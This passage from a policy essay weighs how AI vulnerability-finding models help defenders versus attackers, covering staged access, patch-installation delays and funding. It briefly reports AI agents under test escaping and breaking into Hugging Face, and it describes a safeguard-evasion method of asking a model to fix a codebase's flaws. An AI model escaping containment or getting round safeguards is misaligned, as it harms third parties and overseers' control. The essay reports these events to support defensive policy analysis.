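The volunteer project might end up worse off. Mosk also followed outside researchers who had worked on the code of companies with access. After the launch, those who had worked only on such code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They moved to code where they faced less competition from AI. If some of them move to open-source projects, a browser maker's better tool will leave volunteers with more reports to review.

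The hospital doesn't search for flaws in the software it buys, so the model would affect it mainly through automatic browser updates and a longer list of patches to install. If urgent patches rose from 16 a year to 24 and the hospital still installed only four, the share it installed would fall from a quarter to a sixth.

If a model scored higher at building exploits, the state agency's figure in the table would rise sharply. The volunteer project's might rise too, since a working demonstration makes a report quicker to check, but the hospital's would stay at zero.

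### Three objections

The first objection is that constraints change before the assessment is published. Within about two months, Mozilla went from having a shortage of known flaws to working long days to repair them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly argues that attackers adapt to new defences, which makes models built on past data obsolete. Scores also go out of date, as the Gemini results did. An assessor can keep an assessment useful for longer by including the next constraint and when it will start to bind. For example, the assessment could state that finding flaws is the constraint until the team receives 60 confirmed flaws a month, and that repair is the constraint after that. This statement remains useful after the model changes, and the team can check it against its own queue.

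The complaint that expert estimates are weak is harder to answer. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert was given a figure for a factor without AI and estimated that it would be a third as large with AI. The experts who disagreed most with the group were not reliably less confident. The language model estimated much lower total risk than the experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, and predicted that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm from state espionage. The researchers attribute this partly to how the language model stated its ranges.

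Numbers like these can't support a precise forecast, but they may be good enough to rank the stages. An assessor can test the ranking by moving each estimate to either end of its range. If the ranking changes, the table entry should be "unknown". For defenders, an assessor can often replace the estimate with a measurement, since a browser maker or a hospital can count its own queues and has less reason than a criminal to hide them.

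Finally, plain scores can be compared between models if the test conditions match, whereas two assessors might judge the same hospital's constraints differently. This is a good reason to publish the score along with the judgment. Test conditions matter because, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, offensive capability belongs to the model, the software around it and the test procedure together. IAPS reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of simulated attacks, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Google DeepMind allowed Gemini only 30 commands per challenge. Even when conditions match, scores rank models by skill and don't measure which side gains more from that skill.

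### Decisions the reading could change

Staged access means giving a model to chosen defenders before anyone else. Mosk's results are the best evidence so far on whether it works. After the launch, the number of exploited flaws in these defenders' products did not change relative to other large companies outside China, even though the defenders had published many more flaws. So publishing more flaws doesn't seem to have led to more attacks. But the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. Anthropic also chose participants that were likely to do well. Published flaws rose by only about 40% relative to the other large companies, measured over a shorter period.

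The results fit the assessment of the browser maker, since early access went to organisations with engineers who could make the repairs. They don't show that a volunteer project would benefit from the same access. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, warned in August 2026 that giving AI tools to defenders who can't check the output "delivers noise without signal". It wants the US government to provide training and tested procedures along with the tools.

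The reading could also affect how long a developer delays general release. According to Aspen Digital, the UK AI Security Institute judged that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading models. Suppose defenders have a 150-day lead and spend the first 30 days finding and repairing a flaw. With Lohn and Jackson's average installation delay of 144 days, 57% of machines would have the patch when the lead ran out. If operators installed patches five times faster, 98% would. Without faster installation, delaying the release by another month would raise the share only from 57% to 65%. When installation is the constraint, a developer can do more good by helping operators install patches than by holding the model back for another month.

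Restrictions on what a model will do need the same examination. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aspen Digital describes how Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards, meant to slow attackers down, held up a defender in this case. An assessment that covered the defender's stages might have led developers to approve such users in advance.

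In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks. Riegler and colleagues write that the reported cause was a method of evading the safeguards by asking a model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. A maintainer would make the same request. Officials with an assessment of both sides' constraints could have compared what attackers would gain from the method with the repairs defenders would miss during the suspension.

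Where the constraint is a shortage of people, the obvious remedy is money. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. For a project that already has more reports than it can check, the donations are more useful than the credits. IAPS recommends that the US government copy a German programme that pays maintainers to repair flaws as well as researchers to find them.

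Paying for more developers will not always work, though, because they may not know the code. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* examined what would happen at five organisations if teams could borrow people with the right expertise from one another. The share of critical work they could handle rose by 85 percentage points at one organisation and not at all at another. Changing the order of repairs can also help, without extra spending. In a model of repairs at Apache, an open-source foundation, handling the most severe items first shortened the wait for those items by 227 days with the same staff.

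IAPS cites a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations that run physical equipment applied patches at least monthly. When asked what stood in the way, 48% named a shortage of staff or expertise and 47% named the risk of interrupting operations. AI that did the technical work could help many in the first group, but those in the second would gain more from a spare machine that could take over during a restart.
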